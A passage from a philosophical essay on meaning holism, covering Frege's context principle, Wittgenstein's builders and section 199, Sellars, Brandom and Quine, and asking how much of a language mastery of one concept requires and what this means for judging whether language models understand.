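# Does mastering one concept require mastering a whole language? Holism and the understanding of language models

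## The question and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers of language disagree about how much of a language a person must know to understand one word of it. Some think a word can have meaning on its own. Others, called holists, think the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. The dispute is older than the computer, and language models have revived it. These computer systems learn from very large bodies of text and can now answer questions about almost any word, but the people who study them disagree about whether the systems understand what they produce.

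Suppose a three-year-old says "red" of tomatoes, fire engines and her own boots, and never says it of grass. She has no answer when asked whether red is a colour, or whether a ball could be red all over and green all over at the same time. Does she have the concept of red? A person has a concept if she can think of things as being of a certain kind, for example as red, as money or as a promise. The child sorts things by colour, but she does not know that she is doing so, or that one colour rules out another. Some people will say that she has the concept but lacks some information about it. Others will say that anyone who might allow a ball to be red and green all over does not yet have the concept. It helps a little to speak of mastery, the ability to use a concept correctly across the range of its uses, because mastery comes in degrees and the child can have some of it, but we still have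 to decide which uses belong to the range.

Real children are somewhat like this one. Saji, Imai and Asano (2020), in *Acquisition of the Meaning of the Word Orange Requires Understanding*, asked 57 Japanese-speaking children aged three to five, and 19 adults, to name 93 colour swatches. Even the youngest could apply most of the colour words to suitable colours, but children take longer to learn adult-like boundaries between neighbouring words. The study's full title, which goes on to name red, pink and purple, states its conclusion that a child needs the neighbours of "orange" to get "orange" right. *Symbol grounding and system construction in the color lexicon*, which followed Japanese two-year-olds month by month on the words for eight colours, also describes the learning as the construction of a system. This interdependence is modest. Where "red" stops depends on where "orange" starts,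 but the swatch task doesn't test whether a child needs "money" or "Tuesday" before she can have "red".

### Three questions that run together

People who argue about whether the child has the concept may be answering quite different questions.

They may be asking what makes the word "red" mean red, and not green or round. Cariani (2017), in *A Context Principle for the 21st Century*, uses a street sign to illustrate this kind of question. A red octagon marked STOP means that drivers must stop before they cross, and it means that because a traffic authority set up the convention and enforces it. A theory of what fixes a word's meaning likewise explains why the word means what it does. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, separates this inquiry from the linguist's work on how the meanings of words combine in sentences, and thinks that linguists can do that work without paying much attention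 to holism.

Or they may be asking what the speaker must be able to do to have mastered the word. The word "red" had its meaning in English before the child was born. She can use it to ask for the red cup and get it, but that doesn't settle how far she has mastered it. Mastery also doesn't require knowing what fixed the word's meaning, just as most drivers obey stop signs without knowing which authority put them up.

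Then there is the observer. What entitles a parent, a teacher or an experimenter to say that the child has mastered "red"? Evidence and fact can come apart in both directions here. A traveller with a phrasebook may convince a waiter that he speaks Greek. A patient who has lost her speech after a stroke may understand everything the nurse says and have no way of showing it. (Some philosophers, Wittgenstein's followers above all, think that the tie between understanding and its public signs is closer than these examples suggest. Even they have to say which signs count, and when.)

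These questions are easy to confuse. Suppose that the meaning of "red" does depend on the meanings of the other colour words. We would still need a further premise to conclude that a child without those words does not understand "red", and a further premise to conclude from this that her success with tomatoes is no evidence of understanding. Stainton's *The Context Principle* reports that the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett kept the philosophical account of what meaning rests on apart from the psychological account of how people come to grasp it.

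### Atomism, molecularism and holism

Atomism, molecularism and holism are accounts of what fixes a word's meaning. Their differences are clearer with the verb "buy" than with "red".

An atomist holds that a word's meaning depends on no other word. "Buy" means what it does because of some connection, usually a causal one, between the word and acts of buying in the world, and that connection could hold in a language with no word for selling. Jerry Fodor, a leading atomist, even claimed, Block reports, that there could be a mind with only one belief. Such a mind might believe that somebody is buying something and have no beliefs about money, owners or goods. Atomism is hard to believe about "buy" but easier to believe about "red", and atomists tend to use examples like "red". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) observes that it is natural to use "red" and "cat"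 on their own, but not "of" and "unless".

A molecularist holds that a word's meaning depends on a limited group of other words. Block's example is "chase", which a molecularist might explain as "try to catch". For "buy", the group might be "sell", "pay" and "own", since buying something means coming to own it by paying the seller. The view is attractive because two people with opposite opinions about capitalism can still mean the same by "buy" if they share those few links. But it is hard to explain why the group ends where it does. If someone doesn't know that a purchase can put the buyer in debt, it is unclear whether he lacks part of the meaning of "buy" or merely doesn't know a fact about buying.

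A holist thinks that the group has no such end. "Own" leads to "steal" and to "law", "law" leads to "court" and "promise", and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links "squirrel" to "Australia" in three steps, by way of "animal" and "koala". It defines holism strictly, as the view that what determines the meanings of words is so interconnected that a change in the meaning of any one word changes the meanings of all the others.

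Full holism should be distinguished from the weaker claim that the *determinants* of meaning are interconnected, so that a change in how people use "debt" alters the facts that determine the meaning of "buy". On the weaker claim, "buy" could still keep the same meaning. Similarly, the prices in a shop that rounds to the nearest pound depend on its costs, but many small changes in cost leave every price the same. According to the encyclopedia entry, someone who refutes both atomism and molecularism has established at most the weaker claim. To reach full holism, they must add that every change in the determinants changes the meaning, and for that they need an account of what meaning is.

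Whether holism about meaning is true does not settle what a speaker must be able to do to master a concept. A holist can still say that a six-year-old who buys sweets understands "buy" fairly well, and an atomist can deny that an adult who cannot tell buying from borrowing has mastered it.

### Frege's step from the word to the sentence

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege resolved "never to ask for the meaning of a word in isolation" and to look instead at whole sentences in which the word occurs. Philosophers call this the context principle.

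Frege wanted to explain what number words mean. If we ask what the word "one" stands for on its own, nothing in the world seems to be the answer. The most likely candidate is a picture in somebody's mind, but that would make arithmetic a study of mental pictures, which Frege regarded as a serious error. If we ask instead what "one" contributes to a sentence, such as how "One dog died" differs from "No dog died", we no longer need a picture.

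Frege stated the principle four times in the book, and not always in the same sense. As Cariani's comparison of the passages shows, section 106 is about how to explain a word's meaning, while sections 60 and 62 are worded as if a word outside a sentence had no meaning at all. The stronger wording is hard to believe if taken literally, since anyone who knows the name "Michelle Obama" can say whom it refers to without hearing it in a sentence. Stainton distinguishes three readings of the principle: a rule of method for people who study meaning, a claim that words get their meaning only from what they do in sentences, and a psychological claim that people can understand words only within whole sentences. The principle can therefore be taken as an answer to the question about the word or to the question about the speaker, and a reader who accepts it as an answer to one may not notice that he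 is using it to answer the other.

Dummett argued for stopping at the sentence because it is the smallest unit with which a speaker can assert, ask or order anything. In Wittgenstein's terms, it is the smallest unit with which one can make a move in a language-game, a stretch of speech together with the activity it belongs to. If you say "I'll buy it" to a market trader, you owe him money, whereas saying "buy" out of nowhere does nothing. There is also a threat of endless regress if words get their meaning from larger units and every larger unit gets its meaning from something larger still. Sentences look like a good place to end the explanation because a speaker can do something with a sentence alone.

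Stainton objects that people communicate with less than a sentence all the time. Someone holds up a letter and says "From Spain". Children begin with single words, like the child who calls out "red" at a tomato. Stainton does not think this refutes the claim that meaning comes from sentences, but it removes a key premise of Dummett's argument for that claim, so anyone who still wants to hold it needs another argument. That seems right, and it also makes the sentence look like a less natural boundary than Frege's successors supposed.

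Some philosophers extended Frege's principle that a word has meaning only in the context of a sentence. Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, argued that if a word's meaning is only an abstraction from all the sentences in which it occurs, Frege could have added that a word has meaning only in the context of the whole language. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, had already moved from the term to the statement, and then to the whole of science, but he was looking for the unit that experience can count for or against, which is not obviously the same as the unit of meaning. (He credited Bertrand Russell with the move to the statement in the original text, and Frege in the 1961 version.) Wittgenstein's remark that to understand a sentence is to understand a language sounds similar but may not make the same claim. Dummett accepted Frege's principle but resisted extending it to the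 whole language, and the two positions are consistent.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict how a text continues. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "buying" might become "buy" and "ing". For each token, the network looks up a vector, a list of numbers, often thousands of them. It then recalculates each vector, layer after layer, using the tokens that came before, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The network uses the final result to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "She went to the market to", the token "buy" should get a fairly high probability and "unless" a tiny one.

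Training compares this forecast with the token that followed. If the network gave that token the probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An automatic procedure then changes the network's adjustable numbers, of which large models have billions, slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and nobody has to enter a definition of "buy" at any stage.

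A network with only this training continues texts, and it may continue a question with more questions. So developers train it further on sample answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programs and sums. Many current models also take in images, and many can search the web or run software. A "text only" model is therefore an idealised case. It is useful in argument because it isolates what words alone can supply, but conclusions about it may not apply to the systems in use.

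The idealised model produces the answers that red is a colour and that nothing can be red and green all over, but it has never picked out a tomato. The child can do that but cannot answer the questions. Most people acquire both abilities within a few years, so there was little practical need to decide how much each counted towards having the concept. People who talked fluently about buying had bought things, so a listener could treat their talk as good evidence of everything that usually goes with it.

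The model became fluent in a different way than people do, so three questions need separate answers. The first is where its words get their meaning. Perhaps they have meaning only because the people who wrote the text had already given them one, or perhaps the model's own workings contribute something. Either way, the second question is what the model would have to do, apart from answering, to count as having mastered "buy", and the third is whether its answers justify saying that it has.

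A person's view of meaning affects what they expect to find in a language model. An atomist who thinks that "red" gets its meaning from causal contact with red things will look for that contact, and in a text-only model will find at most an indirect kind, through the people who wrote its training text. A holist who locates meaning in the relations among words has a more promising case that the model understands, since it learned from those relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now includes, among the theories that lead to holism, the view that an expression's meaning lies in its distribution across a body of text, and it associates this view with large language models. But holism can also count against the model. If mastering one word required mastering all the others, then a failure with "promise" or "pain" would be a reason to doubt that the model had mastered "buy".

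## Wittgenstein on understanding a sentence and understanding a language

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote at least twice, about ten years apart, that to understand a sentence is to understand a language. The remark appears in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34, and in section 199 of *Philosophical Investigations*, the main work of his later years. He prepared the final manuscript of the *Investigations* in 1945 but withdrew it from publication at the last minute (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, 2002), and it came out in 1953, two years after his death. The remark hardly changes between the two books, but the surrounding text does, which affects how much of a language someone must understand in order to understand a sentence.

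### From a calculus to a technique

The background to both versions is Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Grammar* (1969), which he wrote between 1931 and 1934, largely before he began dictating the *Blue Book*. In it he compares a language with a calculus, a system of signs that people operate by exact rules, as in arithmetic. On this comparison, to understand a language is "to take a symbolism as a whole". Interpreting a sign is a step in the calculus, and the meaning of a word is its role in the calculus.

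If language is like this, the remark about sentences sounds natural. A pupil who writes 12 after "7 + 5" but has no idea what to do with "7 + 6" has not understood "7 + 5" either. He has learned to write 12 when he sees a certain row of marks. But in *Philosophical Grammar* Wittgenstein also raises a doubt about the comparison. He thinks we can imagine calculating with the word "red", and then asks what would correspond to the calculus in the case of "oh".

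In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein starts from a different puzzle. Ink marks on their own do nothing, so what gives a written sentence its life? He says that if we had to name the life of the sign, we should have to say that it was its use. He argues against the view that a mental picture gives the sentence its life. On that view, a man who hears the order to fetch a red flower carries a red image in his mind and looks for a flower that matches it. Wittgenstein suggests replacing the image with something visible, such as a chart that pairs the names of colours with coloured squares. The man can then run his finger from the word to the square and look for a flower that matches. But the square is only another mark on paper, and if the word was dead by itself, it is hard to see why adding a square should bring it to life. Besides, people usually just walk up to a red flower and pick it, without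 consulting a mental image.

Wittgenstein then says that a sentence gets its significance from a system of signs, the language it belongs to, and adds: "Roughly: understanding a sentence means understanding a language." He offers the system of signs as an alternative to the mental picture. He wants his students to look at the sentence's place in a language instead of looking for something hidden that accompanies it. The passage gives little guidance on how much of the language a speaker needs, because he is not comparing the whole of a language with a part of it.

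In the *Brown Book*, dictated the following year, Wittgenstein considers whether a speaker must have in mind the expressions with which his words contrast. He concludes that it is enough that "these contrasts should exist in the system of language which he is using". A man who says "Bring me a slab" need not be thinking of "Bring him a slab" or "Bring me two slabs", but his language must contain some such sentences if his order is to consist of four separate words. The contrasts in this example come from a few similar sentences, not from all the rest of English.

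In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein tends to use the word "roughly" when he puts a piece of advice into the form of an equation. A few pages before the remark about sentences, he divides explanations of meaning "very roughly" into verbal definitions and definitions by pointing, and tells his students that the roughness of the division is important. In the remark about sentences, he uses the word to concede that understanding a sentence is not strictly the same as understanding a language. A tourist who has learned to ask for the station in Hungarian, and can follow the answer, understands a sentence of Hungarian but does not understand Hungarian.

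The word "roughly" also covers a shift from signs to people. Wittgenstein first claims that a sentence gets its significance from a system, then that understanding a sentence means understanding a language. He could defend this step by arguing that if the life of a sentence is its use in a language, then to understand the sentence is to know that use. But a person may know the use of one sentence well without knowing the use of distant sentences at all.

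Later in the same notes Wittgenstein comes close to saying this. He imagines a water diviner who claims to feel in his hands that there is water three feet under the ground. The diviner argues that his listener must understand him, since the listener knows what "three feet under the ground" and "I feel" mean. Wittgenstein replies that he knows what the first phrase means "in certain contexts", such as when someone has measured the depth or is about to dig. He therefore understands the phrase in some contexts but not yet in others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding a phrase requires understanding a whole language.

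In section 199 Wittgenstein asks whether one man could follow a rule only once in his life. He thinks not, because following a rule, making a report, giving an order and playing chess are customs. He then repeats the remark about sentences, this time without "roughly", and adds, "To understand a language means to have mastered a technique." In the Big Typescript of 1933, the corresponding heading has "calculus" instead of "technique". Similarly, he says in *Philosophical Grammar* that St Augustine's account of how he learned to speak describes a calculus, and in section 3 of the *Investigations* that it describes a system of communication.

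In *Philosophical Grammar*, Wittgenstein already equates understanding a word with being able to apply it. His later work changes the kind of ability he has in mind, from operating a calculus to mastering a technique. The rules of a calculus settle each step in advance, and it makes sense to ask whether somebody has command of all of them. A technique such as carpentry has no complete list of rules. People learn it by practice and get better at it, and someone can be a competent carpenter without ever having built a staircase.

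So although Wittgenstein no longer says "roughly", he makes much the same concession with the word "technique". By this time he was also defending inexact language in its own right. Hertzberg (2007), in *Very General Facts of Nature*, discusses Wittgenstein's example "Stand roughly here", which is a perfectly good instruction when both people know they are getting ready for a photograph.

### What pointing can teach

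Wittgenstein's best argument that nobody can understand a word entirely by itself concerns ostensive definition, explaining a word by pointing at something. In the *Blue Book* he points to a pencil and says "this is tove". The listener may take "tove" to mean pencil, or round, or wood, or one, or hard. Sections 28 to 31 of the *Investigations* develop the point. Someone points to two nuts and says that this is called "two". The definition is exact, but the listener may think "two" is the name of this group of nuts. The speaker can prevent the mistake by saying "This *number* is called 'two'", but only if the listener already understands "number". Similarly, "This is the king" tells a person how to use a chess piece only if he already knows the game apart from the shape of the king.

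We can set the argument out as follows:

1. Any act of pointing and naming fits several different uses of the new word.
2. A learner has understood the definition only if she can go on to use the word in the intended way.
3. The pointing does not by itself pick out the intended use.
4. So something else has to pick it out, and this can only be the circumstances together with what the learner is already able to do.
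5. Therefore a person can learn the use of a word from an ostensive definition only if she already has some of the abilities that belong to that kind of use.

In section 33, Wittgenstein imagines an opponent who says that the learner needs no such preparation because she can guess what the speaker is pointing to. But she can guess the number only if she could do something with the answer. Suppose she cannot tell two shoes from three, match cups to saucers, or do anything else in which number matters. Then nothing would make it true that she had guessed the number rather than the heap or the shape, because, as Wittgenstein says in section 29, how she takes the definition is seen in how she goes on to use the word.

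The argument is good, but it proves less than Wittgenstein sometimes claimed. In *Philosophical Grammar* he says that one must understand "a great deal of a language" to understand an ostensive definition. In the example of the two nuts, the learner needs some experience with small numbers, but she doesn't need colour words or a word like "mortgage". To understand "sepia", his example in section 30, she needs to realise that the speaker is explaining the name of a colour.

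The abilities don't have to be linguistic either. Wittgenstein describes a man who has learned simple board games by watching them, then harder ones, without ever hearing or stating a rule. If someone shows this man a chess set with unfamiliar pieces and says of one, "This is the king," he will understand. The argument needs such cases to be possible, because if learning any word required already knowing another, no child could learn her first. Wittgenstein therefore distinguishes ostensive definition from training, in which adults get a child to respond to words before she can ask what anything is called.

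A holist might argue that "two" requires some grasp of number, which requires some grasp of sameness, and so on through the whole language. But if each ability requires only a little of the next, it doesn't follow that "two" requires the last one. The requirement may weaken along the chain until none remains, and the examples of the nuts and the sepia don't show otherwise.

Chess seems to support holism more, because a king is a piece that the opponent tries to checkmate, and it is hard to explain checkmate without explaining how the other pieces move. If a language were one large calculus, the same would be true of every word, and a learner would need nearly the whole language before she could learn anything from a definition. But if a language is a collection of many activities, she needs only the activity to which the word belongs. So the change from "calculus" to "technique" weakens the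 support that chess gives holism. Even in chess, a player doesn't need every rule to know which piece is the king, and many beginners know this before they learn about capturing *en passant*.

### Four words on a building site

Section 2 of the *Investigations* describes a language with four words. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and his assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein asks the reader to think of this as a complete primitive language, and in section 6 he says that it could be the whole language of a tribe. If Wittgenstein is right, the assistant who understands "Slab!" understands a whole language. The remark about sentences and languages would then be true of him, but it would require him to understand only four words.

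Wittgenstein invented the builders to illustrate a picture suggested by Augustine's account of learning to speak, on which words are names of objects, and not to measure the smallest possible language. The picture fits the builders' language. Richard Raatzsch, in an essay in Philipp and Raatzsch's *Essays on Wittgenstein* (1993), takes the example as a methodological device. Once we see a language for which the picture is adequate, we see how little of our own language it covers. The device works even if the example is somewhat artificial. But the claim that the builders' language is complete is still open to dispute, and Rush Rhees thought it was false.

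Rhees was Wittgenstein's student and friend, and later one of his literary executors. In "Wittgenstein's Builders", published around 1960, he found it impossible to imagine people who used these four words to give these orders on this job and otherwise never spoke. His objection was not that four words are too few. He asked whether the builders would say nothing about the work when they got home, and whether they could not discuss what had gone wrong if a stone did not fit. Rhees thought that if the builders have only these calls, the calls are signals, and a child who has learned to respond to them has not learned to speak.

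According to Rhees, a speaker has some sense of how one remark bears on another, and he can mean what he says or fail to mean it. Hertzberg's *Rhees on the Unity of Language* describes Rhees's example of a teacher who helps a pupil practise French by holding a sham conversation with him. The pupil constructs correct French sentences and the teacher gives suitable French replies. The pupil is certainly acquiring a technique, but neither of them tells the other anything. In a note of July 1958, which Hertzberg quotes, Rhees suspects that Wittgenstein treated his language-games as too self-contained, partly because he neglected the difference between learning to speak and "learning the mastery of a technique". This objection applies to the wording of section 199 as well as to the example of the builders.

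Cockburn, in *Rush Rhees*, uses an example to show what Rhees found missing. A woman agrees with me that John is not really to blame for what has happened, but in later conversations she speaks as if we had never discussed it. I may then begin to doubt whether we were really talking with each other, even though each of her sentences made sense when she said it. Cockburn allows that some exchanges don't raise this doubt. If I ask a waitress for coffee and she brings it, there is no further question whether we communicated. The orders on the building site are like the order for coffee, and Rhees's difficulty is that the builders are supposed to have no other kind of exchange.

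Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had also been Wittgenstein's student and friend, defended the example in "Language Game (2)" (1989), an essay for a volume in Rhees's honour. He held that the four calls could be a people's entire language, though a primitive one, because they would have a real use in those people's lives. This view has some merit. If the assistant brings a beam when the builder has called for a slab, he has made a mistake, and the builder can push the beam away and call again. Because the assistant can obey a call wrongly, in the course of work that both men understand, the call is more than a noise that sets off a movement.

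In a note in the posthumous collection *Zettel*, Wittgenstein considers the worry that the builders might be acting mechanically. He agrees that their life would have to be like ours in many respects, and admits that he had said nothing about this. But he insists that their thinking, like their language, could be rudimentary.

In section 18 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks those who find the builders' language incomplete, because it consists only of orders, whether our own language is complete, and whether it was complete before it acquired the symbols of chemistry and the notation of the calculus. He compares these additions to new suburbs of an old city and asks how many houses or streets it takes before a town begins to be a town.

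This is a good reply to someone who thinks that a language must contain questions and reports as well as orders. It is a weaker reply to Rhees, who wanted what people say on one occasion to be connected with what they say on others, and would not have been satisfied with a few more types of sentence. The vagueness of "town" also has limits, since one house is not a town even though we cannot say how many houses make one. *Wittgenstein on 'Primitive' Languages* suggests that claiming to imagine the builders' language as a whole language may be like claiming to imagine a four-sided triangle, with the vagueness of "language" and "complete" hiding the contradiction.

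Malcolm's side of the dispute is most convincing when we imagine the rest of the builders' lives, including the builder's irritation at the wrong stone, the assistant's embarrassment, and perhaps a joke in which someone calls "Slab!" at the dinner table. But each of these additions gives the words uses beyond the orders on the job, which is what Rhees said they needed. Without these additions, it is hard to say why the assistant differs from a dog that fetches on command. So Rhees seems to be right that the example, taken strictly as Wittgenstein describes it, is at best a doubtful case of a language. This doesn't mean Rhees thought that one must know a whole language to understand one of its sentences. He opposed both dividing language into separate compartments and treating it as a single formal system, and he admitted that it was very difficult to say how the things people say on different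 occasions are related.

### How much section 199 demands

We can read section 199 strongly or weakly. On the strong reading, understanding a sentence requires understanding the entire language it belongs to. On the weak reading, it requires mastering some practice in which the sentence is one move among others.

Some of the texts favour the strong reading. In *Philosophical Grammar* Wittgenstein speaks of taking a symbolism as a whole, and in the *Blue Book* he speaks of *the* language to which a sentence belongs. Section 199 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, which doesn't include the word "roughly", does look like a definition. His late remark in *On Certainty* that we first come to believe a whole system of propositions may also seem to favour the strong reading, but it is about beliefs and needs a separate argument.

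The strong reading has consequences that Wittgenstein could hardly have accepted. A farmer in 1600 understood "Shut the gate". His great-grandson still understood it after mathematicians had added the notation of the calculus to the language, although he didn't know that notation. No one knows every part of English, so on the strong reading no one understands any sentence of English. A defender can reply that understanding a sentence requires only a partial understanding of the whole language. But most people's partial understanding of English consists in mastering some of its practices and not others, so this reply turns the strong reading into the weak one.

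The immediate context also points to the weak reading. Wittgenstein is denying that there could have been just one occasion in history on which someone gave an order or made a report. His denial requires a regular practice in which people give and obey orders on many occasions, but not that someone who gives an order must also know how to tell a story or do a sum. He writes that to understand a sentence is to understand "a language", and he has already made clear in section 2 of the *Investigations* that he thinks a language can be very small.

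The weak reading is therefore the better one for the *Investigations*, while the passages that compare language with a calculus fit the strong reading more easily. The *Blue Book* lies somewhere between the two. But the weak reading sets only a minimum, which is the same for every sentence. It leaves open whether a person can master "two" with fewer other words than she needs for "promise", and where the list of additional words ends. Section 199 therefore does not give Dummett the answer he needed, since he accepted that words depend on one another but denied that each depends on all the rest.

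## How much of a language one concept requires

On the weak reading of section 199, anyone who understands a sentence has mastered some practice, but the section doesn't specify how large a practice a given word requires. We can make this question more exact by writing R(*c*, *d*) for "mastery of *c* requires mastery of *d*". For example, R(buy, sell) is the claim that nobody can master "buy" without mastering "sell".

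R relates concepts, not the words of a particular language. Gaifman (1996), in *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?*, points out that a beginner in English could understand "male" but not "female", because he could translate only the first word into his own language. If the concepts male and female have to be acquired together, that is because of what it takes to think of an animal as male. R is also about speakers, whereas several of the arguments below are about what fixes a word's meaning. Those arguments bear on R only if we add a further premise.

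### Some others, certain others, all others

People who say that nobody can have just one concept may mean one of three things. The *minimum claim* is that every concept requires some others, no matter which. The *partner claim* is that every concept requires certain particular others, as "buy" perhaps requires "sell". The *total claim* is that every concept requires all the others. Only the total claim implies that mastering one concept requires mastering a whole language.

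On the minimum claim, anyone who has mastered *c* must have mastered some other concept *d*, which may differ from person to person. Similarly, a committee may need five members present to vote without needing any particular member. Mastering "red" might require mastering some other concepts, even if someone could master "red" without any given one of them. The partner claim is stronger because it requires everyone who has mastered *c* to have mastered the same *d*. The minimum claim therefore doesn't establish R(*c*, *d*) for any pair of concepts, and a person with only ten concepts could satisfy it.

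The partner claim implies the total claim only if R is transitive (if R(*c*, *d*) and R(*d*, *e*), then R(*c*, *e*)) and chains of requirements lead from every concept to every other.

Mastery comes in degrees, so R may not be transitive. If mastery were all or nothing, R would be transitive, because if nobody has "buy" without "own", and nobody has "own" without "lend", then nobody has "buy" without "lend". But suppose we mark mastery out of ten, and that an 8 in "buy" requires a 5 in "own", and an 8 in "own" requires a 5 in "lend". Someone with an 8 in "buy" may have only a 5 in "own", which may require a 2 in "lend", or nothing at all. A requirement holds along the whole chain only if each step requires at least the level of mastery that the next step assumes.

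Let us be generous to the holist and treat R as transitive anyway. Here are eight concepts, with an arrow from *c* to *d* for R(*c*, *d*) and a double arrow where the requirement runs both ways:

```
buy ⇄ sell ⇄ money → own ⇄ lend

red ⇄ green ⇄ colour
```

Someone could dispute each arrow, but all are plausible. Nobody can buy unless somebody sells, and people ordinarily buy with money. To grasp owning, a child has to understand that a toy in her hands can still belong to her brother, and she needs the same understanding to grasp lending. But she can understand this long before she handles money, so no arrow leads back from "own" to "money".

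If we follow the arrows from "buy", we reach only "sell", "money", "own" and "lend". From "own" we reach only "lend", and from "red" only "green" and "colour". A group of concepts is closed if no arrow leads out of it. "Own" and "lend" form a closed group, as do the three colour concepts. So the partner claim is true of all eight concepts and R is transitive, but the total claim is false.

The holist needs only two more arrows, though. If "lend" required "red" and "colour" required "buy", we could get from any of the eight concepts to any other. Whether the thousands of concepts in a natural language supply the missing arrows depends on what we count as an arrow. The chain from "squirrel" to "Australia" is one candidate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that people believe a squirrel is not a building. With enough negative inferences like this, we could link every concept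 to every other in one step. But these are inferences that a speaker with both concepts can make, and a forest-dweller who has never heard of buildings can know squirrels very well. Counting every such inference as a requirement assumes the total claim without arguing for it.

### The necktie and the parrot

Colours seem to be the hardest examples for the view that having one concept requires having others. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars chose "green" for that reason. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) he imagines John, who sells neckties and learns that some blue ties look green under certain lights. When a customer asks why a tie looks green, John can now answer that the tie is blue and that blue things look green in this light, or that they are standing in daylight and the tie is green.

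Sellars argues that the concept of green includes the ability to tell by looking whether something is green, which requires knowing in what circumstances to look. Someone who calls a thing green has to know that the light is right, not just happen to be in good light. And they can hardly recognise the right circumstances without noticing what the things around them look like, including what colour those things are. So Sellars concludes that nobody has the concept of green without having "a whole battery of concepts" to which it belongs.

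This looks circular, since John seems to need colour concepts before he can acquire any. Sellars replies that a learner first acquires piecemeal habits of responding to various objects in various circumstances, and that these habits become concepts only when there are enough of them. The reply is coherent, but it implies that during the years in which a child is picking up the habits, she calls tomatoes red without having any concept of red.

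How much the argument proves depends on what we mean by "know". A five-year-old who can't decide whether her socks are blue or black may take them to the window. If that shows that she knows which light is suitable, then "green" requires only a few concepts of light and colour, which plenty of small children have. If she must also be able to explain why she went to the window, very few small children meet the requirement. Neither reading of "know" supports Sellars's further claim that one has no concept of the observable properties of physical things unless one has all of them. Nothing in the necktie story shows that John must know that bells are loud or lemons are sour to sort his ties.

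Robert Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, which became the first chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), turns Sellars's thought into a test of whether something grasps a concept. Someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot sorts things as reliably as a person does, but a thermostat also sorts reliably, and even iron sorts its surroundings in a way, by rusting in some and not in others. According to Brandom, the parrot doesn't grasp what follows from what. It doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's coloured". Grasping a concept means being able, in practice, to tell what its application follows from and what follows from it. Nobody can do this with only one concept, so mastering any concept requires mastering many.

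The parrot is a good example because it is hard to say what else it lacks. A critic could answer that it lacks consciousness, or any interest in colours, but Brandom can fairly reply that "awareness" only names the difference we wanted explained. He concludes only that grasping a concept consists in mastering "at least some" of its inferential relations to others, which is the minimum claim. He would have to say which relations are compulsory to get the partner claim, and replace "some" with "all" to get the total claim. The three-year-old who says "red" of tomatoes passes part of Brandom's test if she objects when somebody calls a tomato green, even if she can't yet answer questions about colour in general.

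### Quine's missing line

A molecularist will want to list the inferences that a speaker has to master. The list for "bachelor" might include the inference to "unmarried" and leave out the inference to "dislikes commitment". Quine's attack on the analytic/synthetic distinction is the best-known reason for thinking that no such list is possible.

Analytic truths are supposed to be true because of what words mean, whatever the facts are, and synthetic truths because of how things are. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* calls the belief in a fundamental division between them a dogma. Quine argues that one way of explaining "analytic" is circular. On this explanation, a truth is analytic if we can turn it into a truth of logic by exchanging synonyms, as "No bachelor is married" turns into "No unmarried man is married". Two expressions are synonyms if we can always exchange one for the other without making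 a true sentence false. In a simple language, however, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may pass this test because they apply to the same animals, even though they differ in meaning. We can separate them by adding sentences that start with "necessarily", but Quine thinks that we understand "necessarily" in the relevant sense only if we already understand "analytic".

From here it seems a short step to holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in this form:

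1. Some of the inferences that involve a word belong to its meaning.
2. If some of them do, all of them do.
3. So all of them do.

Quine's attack is meant to support premise 2. According to this argument, if we can't draw a principled line between inferences that belong to the meaning of "bachelor" and those that don't, we can't justify leaving any out.

Block calls this argument fallacious. There is no principled line between the number of hairs on a bald head and the number on a head that isn't bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Block adds that the argument is also a problem for the holist. If an inference can belong to a word's meaning only if it is analytic, and nothing is analytic, then no inference belongs to the meaning of any word. This would refute premise 1 instead of supporting premise 2.

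The comparison with baldness leaves the molecularist with a problem. Hairs are easy to count, and fewer of them make a head balder, but the inferences that involve "buy" don't come ranked by importance. A molecularist who accepts a blurred line therefore still has to say roughly where it is. Block concedes that the argument is "onto something" here. Philosophical opinion has shifted since 1951, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing optimism about a workable version of the distinction, along with continuing controversy.

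Block also reports a suggestion by David Lewis that helps the molecularist more. A thing may satisfy a description well enough by fitting most of it. If three inferences are closely linked to the meaning of "if", we can let a word mean "if" when it satisfies any two of them. The same idea applies to mastery. Suppose "buy" has five central links, to selling, paying, owning, prices and the contrast with gifts, and a speaker has to grasp any four of them. Then R(buy, *d*) is false for each of the five, because a speaker can master "buy" without that link, even though mastery still requires most of them.

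Strictly speaking, the partner claim may be false of "buy" even though having "buy" requires a lot. Requirements of this sort also spread less easily than arrows, because no particular concept has to start the next chain. "Colour" may work like this too. It is hard to see how anyone could have it without concepts of several specific colours, but blue and yellow would probably do as well as red and green.

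Block mentions, in general terms, the difficulty that a looser description fits more things. Someone who grasps every link on the list except the one to owning may have the concept of hiring and not of buying. So some links have to weigh more than others, and we can't find the weights by counting links. We still need an account of which links matter most, but that gives us no reason to add links between "buy" and "squirrel".

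Another argument for holism also comes from Quine. The logical positivists, an earlier school of empiricists, held that the meaning of a sentence is the way we would verify it. Quine held that experience confirms or refutes sentences only in groups. Together, these claims imply that sentences have meaning only in groups. But anyone who rejects the positivists' view of meaning can accept Quine's view of confirmation without accepting holism about meaning.

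### Doing without links altogether

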